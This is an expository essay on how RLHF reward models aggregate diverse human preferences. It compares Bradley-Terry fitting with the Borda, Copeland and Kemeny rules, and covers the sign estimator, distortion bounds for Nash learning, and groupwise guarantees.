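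Even for one user, the sizes of the inferred gaps depend on how we assume the errors are distributed. Sun and colleagues also describe a version in which the errors follow a normal distribution. In that version, a 99 percent preference implies a gap 3.8 times as large as a 73 percent preference does, compared with 4.6 times in the Bradley-Terry model. If Cara reads tax advice more carefully than recipes, her τ differs between the two, and we can't compare her gaps across them. If she chooses Y every time, no finite gap fits, so we can't distinguish a slight benefit that she always notices from an enormous one.

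Developers also rarely see one person's inconsistency directly. Sun and colleagues contrast a public chatbot leaderboard, where people made more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, with reward modelling, where a response typically appears in only one comparison. The reward model has to infer the missing comparisons from similar responses, usually judged by other people, so the unit of its scores reflects both each person's errors and disagreement between people.

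Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. That is enough if the developer uses the scores to pick the best of several responses. But in the ideal result of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of Y over X by $e^{\beta(r(Y)-r(X))}$, so the size of the gap between their scores also matters. Suppose 99 percent of people prefer a response with its spelling corrected, while only 60 percent recognize that one piece of medical advice is better than another. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of the corrected response by 99 and the odds of the better advice by 1.5, even if the advice is far more important.

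### Two populations with the same win rate

Now pool the choices of many users. For two outputs, the fitted gap is the natural logarithm of Y's win rate divided by X's. To give the method its best chance, suppose that τ is 1 for everyone and that a point is the same amount of benefit for everyone. These two populations produce the same data:

| | Uniform population | Split population |
|---|---|---|
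| Effect of Y compared with X | everyone gains 0.405 | 82% gain 1, 18% lose 6 |
| Chance of choosing Y | 60% | 73% for gainers, 0.2% for losers |
| **Pooled win rate of Y** | 60% | 60% |
| **Fitted gap** | +0.405 | +0.405 |
| **Average gain** | +0.405 | −0.26 |

The fitted gap equals the average gain in the uniform population but has the wrong sign in the split one. Collecting more comparisons only makes the estimate of the 60 percent win rate more precise. Any method that uses only this win rate must give the same answer for both populations, so it cannot be right about both.

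The difference disappears because the logistic curve flattens. Someone who loses 6 already chooses Y only about once in 400 comparisons, so a larger loss can hardly lower that rate. If the 18 percent lost 60 instead of 6, the average gain would fall to about −10, but the win rate would fall by less than 0.05 percentage points.

Halpern and colleagues point out that such pairs of populations exist for any nonlinear relation between gains and choices. If the relation were linear, with every extra point of gain raising the chance of choosing Y by five percentage points, the average gain could be calculated from the pooled win rate. A developer could also tell the two populations apart by recording who made each choice and asking each person several times. In the uniform population everyone would choose Y about 60 percent of the time, while in the split one some people would almost never choose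 it.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80 percent of the total, and that including the information lowers each one's utility by 1 point and raises each other user's by 10. Including it then raises average utility by 1.2 points, but the reward model learns to score answers higher when they leave it out. They also prove that without data on who made each choice, no method can always rank outputs by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair.

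### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda rule

With more than two outputs, the developer has to fit the scores to many win rates at once. We can work out the resulting ranking if the developer knows every win rate exactly and is free to give each output any score.

Suppose that for one prompt, the developer forms each comparison by drawing two outputs independently, with probability D(Z) of drawing output Z. Let P(Y, Z) be the share of users who choose Y over Z, counting an output against itself as half a win. The Borda score of Y is its chance of beating a randomly drawn output:

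$$B(Y) = \sum_Z D(Z)\,P(Y, Z)$$

The model's predicted share for Y over Z is σ(d), where σ is the logistic function and d = r(Y) − r(Z). The proof has four steps.

1. The average penalty for comparisons of Y and Z is $-P \log \sigma(d) - (1-P)\log(1-\sigma(d))$, where P is short for P(Y, Z).
2. As d rises, this penalty changes at the rate σ(d) − P, the prediction minus the true share.
3. Raising r(Y) raises d in every comparison between Y and another output. At the best fit, these effects must cancel, so $\sum_Z D(Z)\,[\sigma(r(Y) - r(Z)) - P(Y,Z)] = 0$. Rearranging gives
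$$B(Y) = \sum_Z D(Z)\,\sigma(r(Y) - r(Z))$$
4. The right-hand side is the same function of r(Y) for every output Y, and it increases with r(Y). One output therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 3 to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 published a method for ranking tournament players. The proof assumes that a best fit with finite scores exists. No such fit exists if one output wins every comparison, because raising its score always improves the fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large scores and prove that the ranking still follows the Borda scores when every pair is equally common.

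### How this differs from counting and summing

The five people choosing a favourite colour show the difference. Two of them rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. To compute totals as well, suppose that, in a common unit, the two value red at 2, green at 1 and blue at 0, and the three value blue at 10, red at 1 and green at 0.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
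| Win rate against red | | 60% | 0% |
| Win rate against blue | 40% | | 40% |
| Win rate against green | 100% | 60% | |
| **Average win rate (Borda)** | 70% | 60% | 20% |
| **Majority victories** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total utility** | 7 | 30 | 2 |

Pairwise counting and summing both rank blue first, but the reward model scores red 0.31 points higher than blue. It predicts that 58 percent of people will choose red over blue, but only 40 percent do. It also predicts that 82 percent will choose red over green, but everyone does. These errors cancel, so red's average win rate is still 70 percent, as the proof requires. Red scores higher than blue because of green, which everyone likes less than red. This is why the assistant that Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained switched to blue once green was gone.

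*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that RLHF can miss an output that a majority prefers to each alternative. This can't happen when a Bradley-Terry model fits the pooled win rates exactly, because a majority then prefers the highest-scoring output to each alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model's ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility even when a majority prefers the option with higher average utility in every pair, as happens here.

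Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, apart from ties, an output's Borda score is the average of its percentiles in the users' own rankings. Fitting one reward model to everyone's choices is therefore like replacing each user's utilities with percentiles and adding them up. This method needs only ordinal information, but about all the outputs, not just the two being ranked. If a user's utilities roughly follow a bell curve, moving from an average output to one a standard deviation better raises the percentile from 50 to 84. Moving from two standard deviations above average to three raises it only from about 98 to just under 100, so very large benefits add little. This hurts the low-income students, but it also limits the influence of a few people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues think catering to such preferences could be dangerous.

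The percentile gain from one output to another depends on how many outputs are ranked between them, and that number has no fixed relation to the size of the benefit. Suppose Ana and Ben rank Y first, X second and V third, while Cara ranks X first, V second and Y third. If every pair is compared equally often, X and Y have equal Borda scores, with four wins each. Now add a paraphrase of V that everyone ranks just below the original. X then has seven wins and Y has six, because Cara ranks one more output between X and Y. X also has the larger total in the original utilities, but the reward model ranks X first because it counts V twice.

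Halpern and colleagues describe a correction to reduce this sensitivity to near-copies. It weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it, so paraphrases share their influence. The developer still has to decide how to measure closeness.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda scores rank outputs in the same order as average utility if users' departures from an output's average utility follow the same distribution for every output and are independent between outputs, with a mild condition on the shape of that distribution. These conditions are plausible when people differ only through idiosyncratic errors, but they fail when one output is much more divisive than another, as with the Pell Grant.

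The Borda rule also rewards misreporting. If the three people who like blue best pretend to prefer green to red, blue gets six wins, green five and red four, so blue now comes first.

### Signs of disagreement in pooled data

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling on a real dataset from Anthropic, in which people judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. The model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful response higher 3.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.4 percent for the model trained only on the helpfulness judgments and 25.1 percent for the model trained on both.

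Their alternative fits a distribution of scores to each response instead of a single score. In one version the distribution is normal, and the predicted win rate depends on the difference between the two means divided by the combined spread. Across many responses, the method can detect that some have less predictable win rates than others. The responses themselves explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone, 77 percent for harmlessness alone and 53 percent for the combined data. In another version, scoring each response by the low end of its distribution lowered the rate of preferring harmful responses to 13.4 percent. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model.

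Pooled data can therefore contain evidence that people apply different standards, but it does not show how much they gain. With only X and Y, a 60 percent win rate could come from a small difference in means with a small spread or from a large difference with a large spread. The assumed shape of the distribution also affects the estimates.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

When several people judge the same pair, developers can replace their answers with the majority's before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this and treat the minority's answers as noise. After this replacement, each P(Y, Z) is 1 if most people prefer Y, 0 if most prefer Z, and one half for a tie. If every pair is equally common, then by the Borda proof, averaging these values ranks outputs by the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests each output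 wins, with ties counting half.

In the colour example, blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so the reward model now ranks blue first. Whenever pairwise counting gives a strict ranking without cycles, the Copeland rule gives the same ranking, because an output that beats Z also beats everything Z beats. In a cycle of three, each output wins once and all three tie. (Majority labels often leave no finite best fit, so the developer again needs a small penalty on large scores.)

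Majority labels make the reward follow the number of beneficiaries more closely, but they discard the size of the majority, so 51 percent and 99 percent produce the same label. In the split population, Y always wins instead of winning 60 percent of the time, and the reward model learns even less about the people who lose 6. If the developer has only one person's answer for each pair, taking the majority doesn't change the labels.

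### When a model can't give every output its own score

Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so changing one response's score also changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies models that add up weighted features. It proves that fitting these models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry method can rank X above Y even if everyone prefers Y. Borda scores never do this. Halpern and colleagues explain that the fit is a compromise across all comparisons. If most comparisons depend on other features, the weights that best fit them can reverse a unanimous preference.

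Majority labels don't solve this. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that any rule of this linear kind that uses only majority preferences must sometimes override a unanimous preference. It also proposes a rule that avoids this by choosing only among rankings that respect unanimous preferences.

Dong and colleagues found that more detailed features can also make a consistent fit harder. If the features don't distinguish X from Z, the model must score them equally, even if people strongly prefer one. Once the features separate them, the pooled choices the model has to fit may form a cycle that no scores can reproduce. In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. That error measures how well the model predicts pooled choices, so a lower error doesn't necessarily mean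 a better estimate of users' total benefit.

### Approval as a reward

Suppose every user gave every output a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a model predicted the chance of a thumbs-up. Its best prediction would be the share of users who approve. Training on that prediction rewards an output according to how many users' own standards it meets. Adding or removing other outputs doesn't change an output's score, unless users adjust their standards to what they have seen.

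The winner can depend on people's standards for approval, even when their preferences stay the same. If each of the five people approves only their favourite colour, blue beats red three to two. If each approves their top two, red wins with five approvals, while blue gets three and green two.

The count also depends on who responds. Suppose an output satisfies 80 percent of users, but only 1 percent of satisfied users rate it, compared with 5 percent of dissatisfied ones. Thumbs-up then make up 44 percent of the ratings. People who care more may be more likely to respond, in which case the ratings contain some information about the size of benefits. But the ratings also depend on how much time people have and where the button is, and the developer can't separate these influences using the totals alone.

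### A system trained to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, made votes the explicit objective. They trained a system to divide money in a game for four players. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same smaller or equal amount, between 2 and 10. Players chose how many coins to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60 percent, and the system decided how to divide it. The training worked as follows:

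1. Use records of people playing the game to train neural networks that imitate their contributions.
2. Let these simulated players vote between two ways of dividing the fund, according to a formula based on human votes.
3. Adjust the system by reinforcement learning to raise the total of their probabilities of voting for it over a chosen rival.
4. Test the system on new people, and use their data to improve the simulated players.

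In the tests, each person played ten rounds under the trained system and ten under a rival, in varying order, and then voted:

| Rival | Vote share of the trained system |
|---|---|
| Equal division of the fund | 66% |
| Payment in proportion to coins contributed | 61% |
| Payment in proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed | 55% |
| System trained on simulated players who only maximize their own earnings | 57% |
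| People trained and paid to win votes | 62% |

These votes are better evidence about who is better off than a quick side-by-side comparison, because each person had experienced both options. Voters also had no reason to misreport, since each option's chance of being used in the bonus rounds equalled its share of the group's votes. The trained system's advantage did not hold when the players' starting amounts were most unequal. In that condition it got 47 percent of votes against a rule that paid players by the share of their own coins they contributed, which was not reliably different from an even split.

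The training objective fell between a count and a sum. A simulated player's chance of voting for the system was a logistic function, with slope 1.4, of the difference in total payouts, each divided by the player's starting amount. Near an even split, a difference of 0.1 raises the chance by about 3.5 percentage points, so small gains nearly add up as in a sum. Going from a difference of 5 to 6 adds less than 0.1 percentage points, so large gains count mostly as single votes. Because payouts are divided by starting amounts, 2 coins for a player who starts with 2 count as much as 10 coins for one who starts with 10. Koster and colleagues chose this measure because it best predicted how people voted, and had not shown that it measured equal benefits.

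A system that needs only a majority can win without the one rich player's vote. When starting amounts were unequal, the version trained on self-interested simulated players more or less ignored that player, who soon stopped contributing, and everyone suffered. The majority therefore had a reason to vote for a system that kept the rich player involved. An assistant's users usually don't depend on each other in this way, since Ana and Ben lose nothing when Cara is worse off. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective.

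*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work alongside systems with other objectives. One of these, the AI Economist, sets taxes in a simulated economy to maximize total income multiplied by a measure of equality. It can compare incomes directly because every simulated worker earns the same currency, and it takes no votes. If a minority gained enough, it could therefore adopt a tax that most workers would reject.

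## How far counts can stand in for sums

A developer who has only users' comparisons may still want to maximize their total benefit. How well a count serves that aim depends on who has the most at stake. Suppose G users gain from Y and L users lose, with an average gain of g among the gainers and an average loss of ℓ among the losers. The total gain from Y is

$$G g - L \ell$$

If G users gain an average of g from Y and L users lose an average of ℓ, the count favours Y when G/L is above 1, and the sum favours Y when G/L is above ℓ/g. When 60 percent of users gain and 40 percent lose, the two rules agree unless the average loss is more than 1.5 times the average gain. With a majority of 51 to 49, they disagree even if the average loss is only 1.05 times the average gain. For Ana, Ben and Cara, G/L is 2 but ℓ/g is 5, so the count favours Y and the sum does not.

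### When the majority is right about the total

The two rules always agree if everyone has the same amount at stake, because ℓ/g is then 1. A classic argument for majority rule relies on equal stakes. The political scientist Douglas Rae argued, and Michael Taylor proved in 1969, that majority rule gives people the best chance of getting their way over many votes if they don't know in advance which side they will be on. This also gives them the largest total benefit if every win is worth the same.

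Counts can also stand in for sums when stakes differ between users, as long as the stakes are unrelated to which side people take. In a large population, the average gainer and the average loser then have about the same amount at stake. Pivato has proved results of this kind.

The population needed for a count to reliably match the sum depends on the size of the majority. Suppose G users gain and L lose, and their stakes have a mean and standard deviation of m. The majority's lead contributes m(G − L) to the total gain, and chance differences in stakes typically add or subtract about m√n, where n is the number of users. With a million users, the chance part is about 1,000m, so a lead of 3,000 users (50.15 percent to 49.85) is almost always enough for the sum to favor the majority. With three users split two to one, the chance part is larger than the lead's contribution.

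Most users prefer Y if the median gain from Y is positive, treating losses as negative gains. The count therefore depends on the median gain, while the sum depends on the mean. In the original example, the median is +1 and the mean is −1. The two can have opposite signs when a minority has unusually large stakes. For instance, most users would be slightly better off without a warning about a drug interaction, because it makes the answer longer, but the warning matters enormously to the few who take both drugs.

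If majority preferences form a cycle, counting and summing must rank at least one pair of options differently, because totals can't form a cycle. In the earlier cycle of X, Y and Z, Y has the largest total and Z the smallest. Majorities prefer X to Y and Z to X, even though the preferred option has the smaller total in both cases. Only the majority preference for Y over Z matches the totals.

When the conditions for agreement hold, counting has another advantage, because users can't gain by exaggerating. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody gains by misreporting if users only report which side they favour on each question and more support never hurts an option.

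In one special case, a count of votes estimates total utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes an older model in which each person's utilities add up to 1 and she votes for one option, with the probability of each choice equal to her utility for it. Someone who values three outputs at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 votes for the first half the time. The expected number of votes for an output is therefore the sum of everyone's utilities for it. Real choices between two responses are also partly random, but their probabilities vary nonlinearly with utility, so the expected number of votes no longer equals the total.

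### How standard fitting discounts strong preferences

The curve limits how much users with strong preferences can influence an ordinary reward model. *The Sign Estimator* analyzes this limit in a setting where each response has features, such as accuracy and length, and each user's utility is a weighted sum of them. The developer wants the users' average feature weights, because these give each response's average utility across users.

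If the differences in features between compared responses follow a bell curve, standard fitting gives a distorted average of users' preferences. It weights each user in proportion to the average of p(1 − p), where p is her chance of choosing a given one of the two responses, so users who choose more consistently count less. The product is 0.25 for a user who chooses at random, about 0.20 for one who chooses the same response 73 percent of the time, and about 0.01 at 99 percent.

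Users with extremely strong preferences still have influence in the limit, although *The Sign Estimator* describes them as ignored. Their weight falls towards zero, but it multiplies utilities that grow at the same rate. A user's weight times the size of her utility gaps is about 0.21 if the gaps are typically 1 point, 0.39 if they are 10 points and 0.40 if they are 100. A user who cares a hundred times as much therefore has about twice the influence.

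Such a limit is enough to produce the wrong answer, as it did for the split population in the previous section. If 70 percent of users gain 1 point from Y and 30 percent lose M points, the average gain is negative when M is above about 2.3. But the users who gain give Y a win rate of at least 0.7 × 73.1 percent, or 51.2 percent, so Y gets the higher fitted score however large M is.

### When the majority of choices reveals the better average

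Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias designed the sign estimator for populations whose differences are symmetric. If the average gain from Y is t, symmetry means that each user who gains t + e can be paired with one who gains t − e.

1. If t is 0, the two users choose Y with probabilities σ(e) and σ(−e), where σ is the logistic function. These add up to 1, so on average the pair chooses Y half the time. The same is true of every pair, so Y's win rate is one half.
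2. If t is positive, every user is more likely to choose Y than in step 1, so the win rate is above one half.
3. If t is negative, every user is less likely to choose Y, so the win rate is below one half.

Most choices therefore go to the output with the higher average utility. For example, if half of users gain 4 from Y and half lose 2, the average gain is 1 and users choose Y in 55 percent of comparisons.

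The users' gains must be symmetric, and symmetric utilities for X and for Y don't guarantee this. In one possible pattern in the split test with three scores, two thirds of users rose by one point and one third fell by two. The scores were spread evenly around 2 under both versions, but the gains were skewed. The win rate of Y is then about 53 percent, even though the average gain is zero.

The sign estimator uses this result by changing the penalty used to fit a reward model. The usual penalty depends on the probability the model gave to each recorded choice. The new penalty is the same for every choice the scores get wrong, however far apart the scores are, and zero for every choice they get right. Minimizing the total gives the scores whose order agrees with as many choices as possible.

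In the previous section's colour example, where standard fitting puts red first, the order blue, red, green agrees with 60, 60 and 100 percent of choices on the three pairs, and the order red, blue, green agrees with 40, 60 and 100 percent. The sign estimator therefore puts blue first, as pairwise counting and summing do. (When every output can have any score and every pair is equally common, this is a voting method called the Kemeny rule.)

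The model scores responses from their features, so the method can combine single judgments of many similar pairs. Majority labels, by contrast, require several people to judge the same pair.

### An ordering without magnitudes

Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which choices the scores predict correctly, so the sign estimator can't determine how large the gaps between scores are. If each output can have any score, the estimator recovers only the order of the outputs, which is enough for picking the best of several responses but not for RLHF.

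The order of responses contains more information when utilities are weighted sums of features. Suppose accuracy counts twice as much as brevity. If users compare enough pairs that trade one against the other, including near-ties, the developer can infer the two-to-one ratio from the order. The only remaining unknown is a common multiplier for all the scores, which the developer can absorb into β, the setting for how strongly training optimizes for the scores.

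The estimate also needs a lot of data to become precise. *The Sign Estimator* proves that, under symmetry and some technical conditions, the error falls roughly with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so the developer needs about eight times as many comparisons to halve the error. For earlier methods that allow similarly varied preferences, the rate gets much worse as the number of features grows.

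Training is also harder, because a small change in the scores usually changes none of the predicted winners, so the penalty doesn't indicate which way to adjust the scores. The researchers replace the penalty with a smooth curve that they gradually sharpen into a step.

The sign estimator also fails in the 70 and 30 percent example, where gains are not symmetric, because Y wins more than half the comparisons. With only two outputs, the estimator always picks the same one as standard fitting. It can improve on standard fitting only when a model has to fit several comparisons at once. A developer also can't use pooled win rates to check whether gains are symmetric. Y had a win rate of 60 percent in both the uniform and split populations in the previous section, but gains were symmetric only in the uniform one.

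### The test on simulated people

The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. They gave the language model GPT-4o-mini a summary of these answers and recorded its probability of preferring one response to the other for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted a utility function with 2,880 features to each simulated person and treated the average of the 200 functions as the truth.

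Both methods learned from simulated choices by these personas. The angle between the estimated and true feature weights was 63 degrees for standard fitting and 41 degrees for the sign estimator. An angle of 0 is a perfect match, and 90 means no relation. Standard fitting ranked about 12 percent of the pairs differently from the true average, compared with 8 percent for the sign estimator. When the researchers increased the variance of the personas' preferences twelvefold, the shares ranked differently rose to 18 and 11 percent.

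Another method uses the record of who made each choice to sort users into groups, then fits a separate reward to each group. It did better than standard fitting with two groups, but its results got worse with three or five. The sign estimator did better than all of these versions without using that record.

The researchers didn't make the personas' preferences symmetric, so the results suggest that the method can tolerate some asymmetry. However, two personas' probabilities for the same pair differed by only about 10 percentage points on average, and increasing the variance stretches the distribution without making it more skewed. The test therefore provides little evidence about cases where a minority has far more at stake. The true average also measures each persona's utility in units of that persona's own inconsistency, so the test assumes these units are equivalent across personas.

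### How bad a count can be

Gölz and colleagues ask how much average utility a method can lose when preferences need not be symmetric. They measure this loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the method delivers half the achievable average utility.

They place every user's utilities between 0 and 1, and give each user a probability of choosing Y over X of

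$$\sigma\big(\eta\,[u(Y) - u(X)]\big)$$

The parameter η measures how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. It equals 1/τ, where τ is the typical size of a user's errors, introduced in the previous section. If η is 5, a user with a stake of 0.1 chooses the better output 62 percent of the time, and a user with the largest possible stake, 1, chooses it 99.3 percent of the time.

The following example, with η at 5, shows why some loss is unavoidable. One output, a, is special, and there are many others:

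| | Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of each other output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 19.9% | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 80.1% | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Average utility** | | 0.199 | 0.080 |

Members of the majority often choose *a* by mistake because they have little at stake, while members of the minority almost never reject it. These effects balance, so *a* wins half its comparisons with every other output. The other outputs also split evenly with each other because every user is indifferent between them. If each user makes one comparison, the data look like coin flips, and no method can find *a* except by luck. With many outputs, a method therefore delivers a benefit of about 0.080 on average when 0.199 was possible, a ratio of 2.48.

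Making the majority's stakes smaller, and adjusting the shares to keep the win rates even, pushes the ratio towards a limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a lower distortion than this limit when there are many outputs and each user makes one comparison:

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

The bound is about 1.08 if η is 1, 2.53 if η is 5, and 5.0 if η is 10. It is lower when choices are noisier, because users with small stakes then make more mistakes than users with large ones, so win rates better reflect the size of the benefits. If users always chose the better output, the count would contain no information about that size. In that older setting, even methods that choose a lottery over outputs have a distortion that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of outputs.

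When users make several comparisons each, a method could look for people who repeatedly choose output a. But the same lower bound applies to any rule that gives little probability to an output that loses to every other by a majority. Standard reward fitting and maximal lotteries are both such rules. If the shares shift slightly, output a loses to every other output by a majority, although it still has by far the highest average utility.

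### Why Nash learning reaches the limit

Nash learning, which trains the assistant towards the maximal lottery, reaches the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. The proof places the logistic curve between straight lines. For a stake between 0 and 1, the curve rises above one half by no more than η/4 times the stake, and by at least σ(η) − 1/2 times the stake. With η at 5, these slopes are 1.25 and 0.493. Averaging over users gives

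$$P(Y \text{ beats } X) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; 1.25\,\bar u(Y) - 0.493\,\bar u(X)$$

where $\bar u$ is average utility. The same inequality holds for lotteries, because both sides are averages over the outputs drawn.

Let Y be a response from the maximal lottery and X a response from the policy with the highest average utility. No policy beats the maximal lottery on average, so the left side is at least zero. Then 0.493 times the highest average utility is at most 1.25 times the lottery's, so their ratio is at most 2.53.

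The guarantee also holds when the developer limits how far the assistant can move from its starting model, but Nash learning is then compared with the best policy within the same limit. Gölz and colleagues prove the guarantee for any starting model and any way of sampling pairs that gives every pair some chance of appearing.

### Weaker guarantees for standard training

If nothing limits how far the model can move from its starting point, standard RLHF puts all its probability on the output with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of RLHF in this case is at most the square of the lower bound, and this square is about 6.4 when η is 5. For large η, the distortion is at least about η, which is twice that of Nash learning. The same bounds apply to chatbot leaderboards that fit a single Bradley-Terry score to each model, so the top-ranked model may not be the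 most useful one on average.

A limit on departure can make RLHF much worse. Suppose η is 5 and there are three outputs:

| | Share of users | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average utility** | | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| **Win rate against c** | | 3.2% | 3.6% | |

When the developer draws outputs for comparison, 99 percent of the draws are c, and a and b share the rest equally. Nearly every comparison involving a or b is therefore against c, and b does slightly better than a in those comparisons because of the minority. The reward model therefore scores b above a, even though users choose a over b 71 percent of the time.

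This would be harmless if the assistant could switch to c, which has the highest score. But suppose the starting model produces a and b equally often and almost never produces c. If the limit keeps c rare but leaves the choice between a and b free, training picks b. Users then get an average of about 0.03 instead of the 0.194 they could have had, a ratio of 6.5. With η at 10 and the other numbers adjusted, the ratio can exceed 600, and Gölz and colleagues prove that it can grow exponentially with η. If the developer doesn't draw the two outputs in a pair independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large even when η is fixed.

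*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, changes the assumption that the outputs people compare can be very different from those the starting model produces. Nika Haghtalab worked on both this paper and the one it answers. The reply studies a version of RLHF that clips rewards, keeping the scores within a fixed range. If no output is more than $e^B$ times as common among the compared outputs as among the starting model's, or the reverse, the distortion in a representative case grows roughly in proportion to ηB.

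When the two distributions match, the distortion is at most proportional to η, which is within a constant factor of the best any method can guarantee. Gölz and colleagues had left this case open. In the example with a, b and c, the mismatch is extreme because c dominates the comparisons but hardly ever appears in the starting model's responses. A developer can avoid this mismatch by having people compare responses sampled from the starting model, which makes RLHF safer but doesn't remove the loss that affects every method.

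### Guarantees for groups of users

An assistant can do well on average across the whole population but poorly for one group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to assistants that can use information about each user to vary their responses. The developer lists the groups in advance, and they can overlap, as beginners and people over 65 might. The method trains one policy so that, within each group, no single lottery beats it by more than a small margin on average. With enough comparisons, the guarantee that Nash learning gives for the population then holds for every group.

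They also prove a stronger guarantee for groups whose members mostly agree. Suppose a group's average utility would be 0.90 if each member got her own favourite output, but the best single lottery for the whole group gives 0.88, a shortfall of 0.02. With η at 5, the method does worse than that lottery by at most 1.53 times the shortfall, apart from sampling error, so the group gets at least 0.849. If everyone in the group shares a favourite that the assistant is free to choose, the loss disappears. The result also applies when the only group is the whole population, so counts can do nearly as well as sums when the population mostly agrees.

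Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and used other ratings to measure average utility. The group that did worst had an average distortion of 1.08 under their method and 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Part of this difference arises because their method serves different coffees to different groups, which ordinary Nash learning doesn't do. Both figures are small, but one person's stake in a choice of coffee is unlikely to be hundreds of times larger than another's.

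### What the 0-to-1 scale assumes

All these bounds assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that η is the same for every user. Gölz and colleagues point out that this is weaker than the usual assumptions in research on distortion, such as that every user's utilities span the same range. It allows one user to have a stake of 1 and another a stake of 0.01. But those numbers describe a difference in benefit only if both users' utilities are already on a common scale.

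Distortion also requires a zero point, which ranking by total utility doesn't. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities leaves that ranking unchanged, but the averages of 0.199 and 0.080 in the earlier example become 1.199 and 1.080, and their ratio falls from 2.48 to 1.11. A developer interpreting a distortion of 2.5 therefore has to define what a utility of zero means.

The value of η depends on the largest stake the scale must include. Gölz and colleagues suggest that if a user picks her worst possible output over her best 1 percent of the time, η is about 4.6 and the guarantee is 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable. But a typical user might choose the better of two recipes 73 percent of the time, and another user's stake in medical advice could be 100 times as large. If the medical stake is 1, the recipe stake is 0.01, and η must be 100 to match the typical user's choices. The guarantee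 is then about 50, so a method could deliver as little as 2 percent of the achievable average.

If users also differ in how carefully they choose, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose 51 percent of users get a utility of 0.001 from X and nothing from Y, while the other 49 percent get 1 from Y and nothing from X. If the majority choose carefully enough to pick X 99.3 percent of the time, and the minority pick Y just as consistently, X wins 51 percent of comparisons. Nash learning without a limit on departure then picks X, although Y's average utility is nearly a thousand times as high. The users would make the same choices if everyone had a stake of 1 and η were 5, but X would then have the higher average utility.

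## Asking users how much better

Large and small stakes can produce the same choices when each user makes a single comparison. A developer can ask for more, such as a second choice from the same user, a choice among three responses, or a rating. It can also record how long each choice takes.

### A second choice or a third option

Suppose an assistant can give a short, medium or long answer. In one population, everyone is indifferent to length and chooses at random. In another, half the users gain 2 points from each step up in length and the other half lose 2 points. Users in the second population choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, extended to three options.

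| | Everyone indifferent | Evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Choose long over medium | 50% | 50% |
| Choose long over short | 50% | 50% |
| Give the same answer twice when comparing long and short | 50% | 96% |
| Choose medium when offered all three | 33% | 12% |

One comparison per user cannot distinguish these populations, because the preferences of the two halves of the split population cancel out in every pair. Giving each user a second comparison can distinguish them, because users who care about length answer consistently. Asking each user to choose among three answers also works, because few people in the split population like the medium answer best.

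Every length has the same average utility in both populations, so the difference matters only to a developer who also wants to avoid large losses. In other cases the difference affects the sum, as in the earlier pair of populations where Y won 60 percent of comparisons but the average gain was positive in one and negative in the other. If each user compares X and Y twice, 36 percent of the uniform population choose Y both times, compared with 44 percent of the split one. But two comparisons per user still don't show how much worse off the losing users are.

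Forced choices also hide ties. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in such data reflects lasting differences between people, ties that people had to break, or both. A "no difference" button would help distinguish ties from lasting differences.

### What the theorems assume

Halpern and colleagues' survey cites two papers for the result that two comparisons per person can reveal the whole mix of preferences, but only one of them proves it. The other, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025), is about choices among three options. It proves that one pairwise choice per person is not enough, using an evenly split population as the example, and uses a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues to show that one choice among three options can be enough.

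Fox's theorem assumes that each user's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that her choices contain logistic errors. For the theorem to hold, extreme weights must also be rare, the responses must vary enough in their features, and the responses a user sees must not depend on her preferences.

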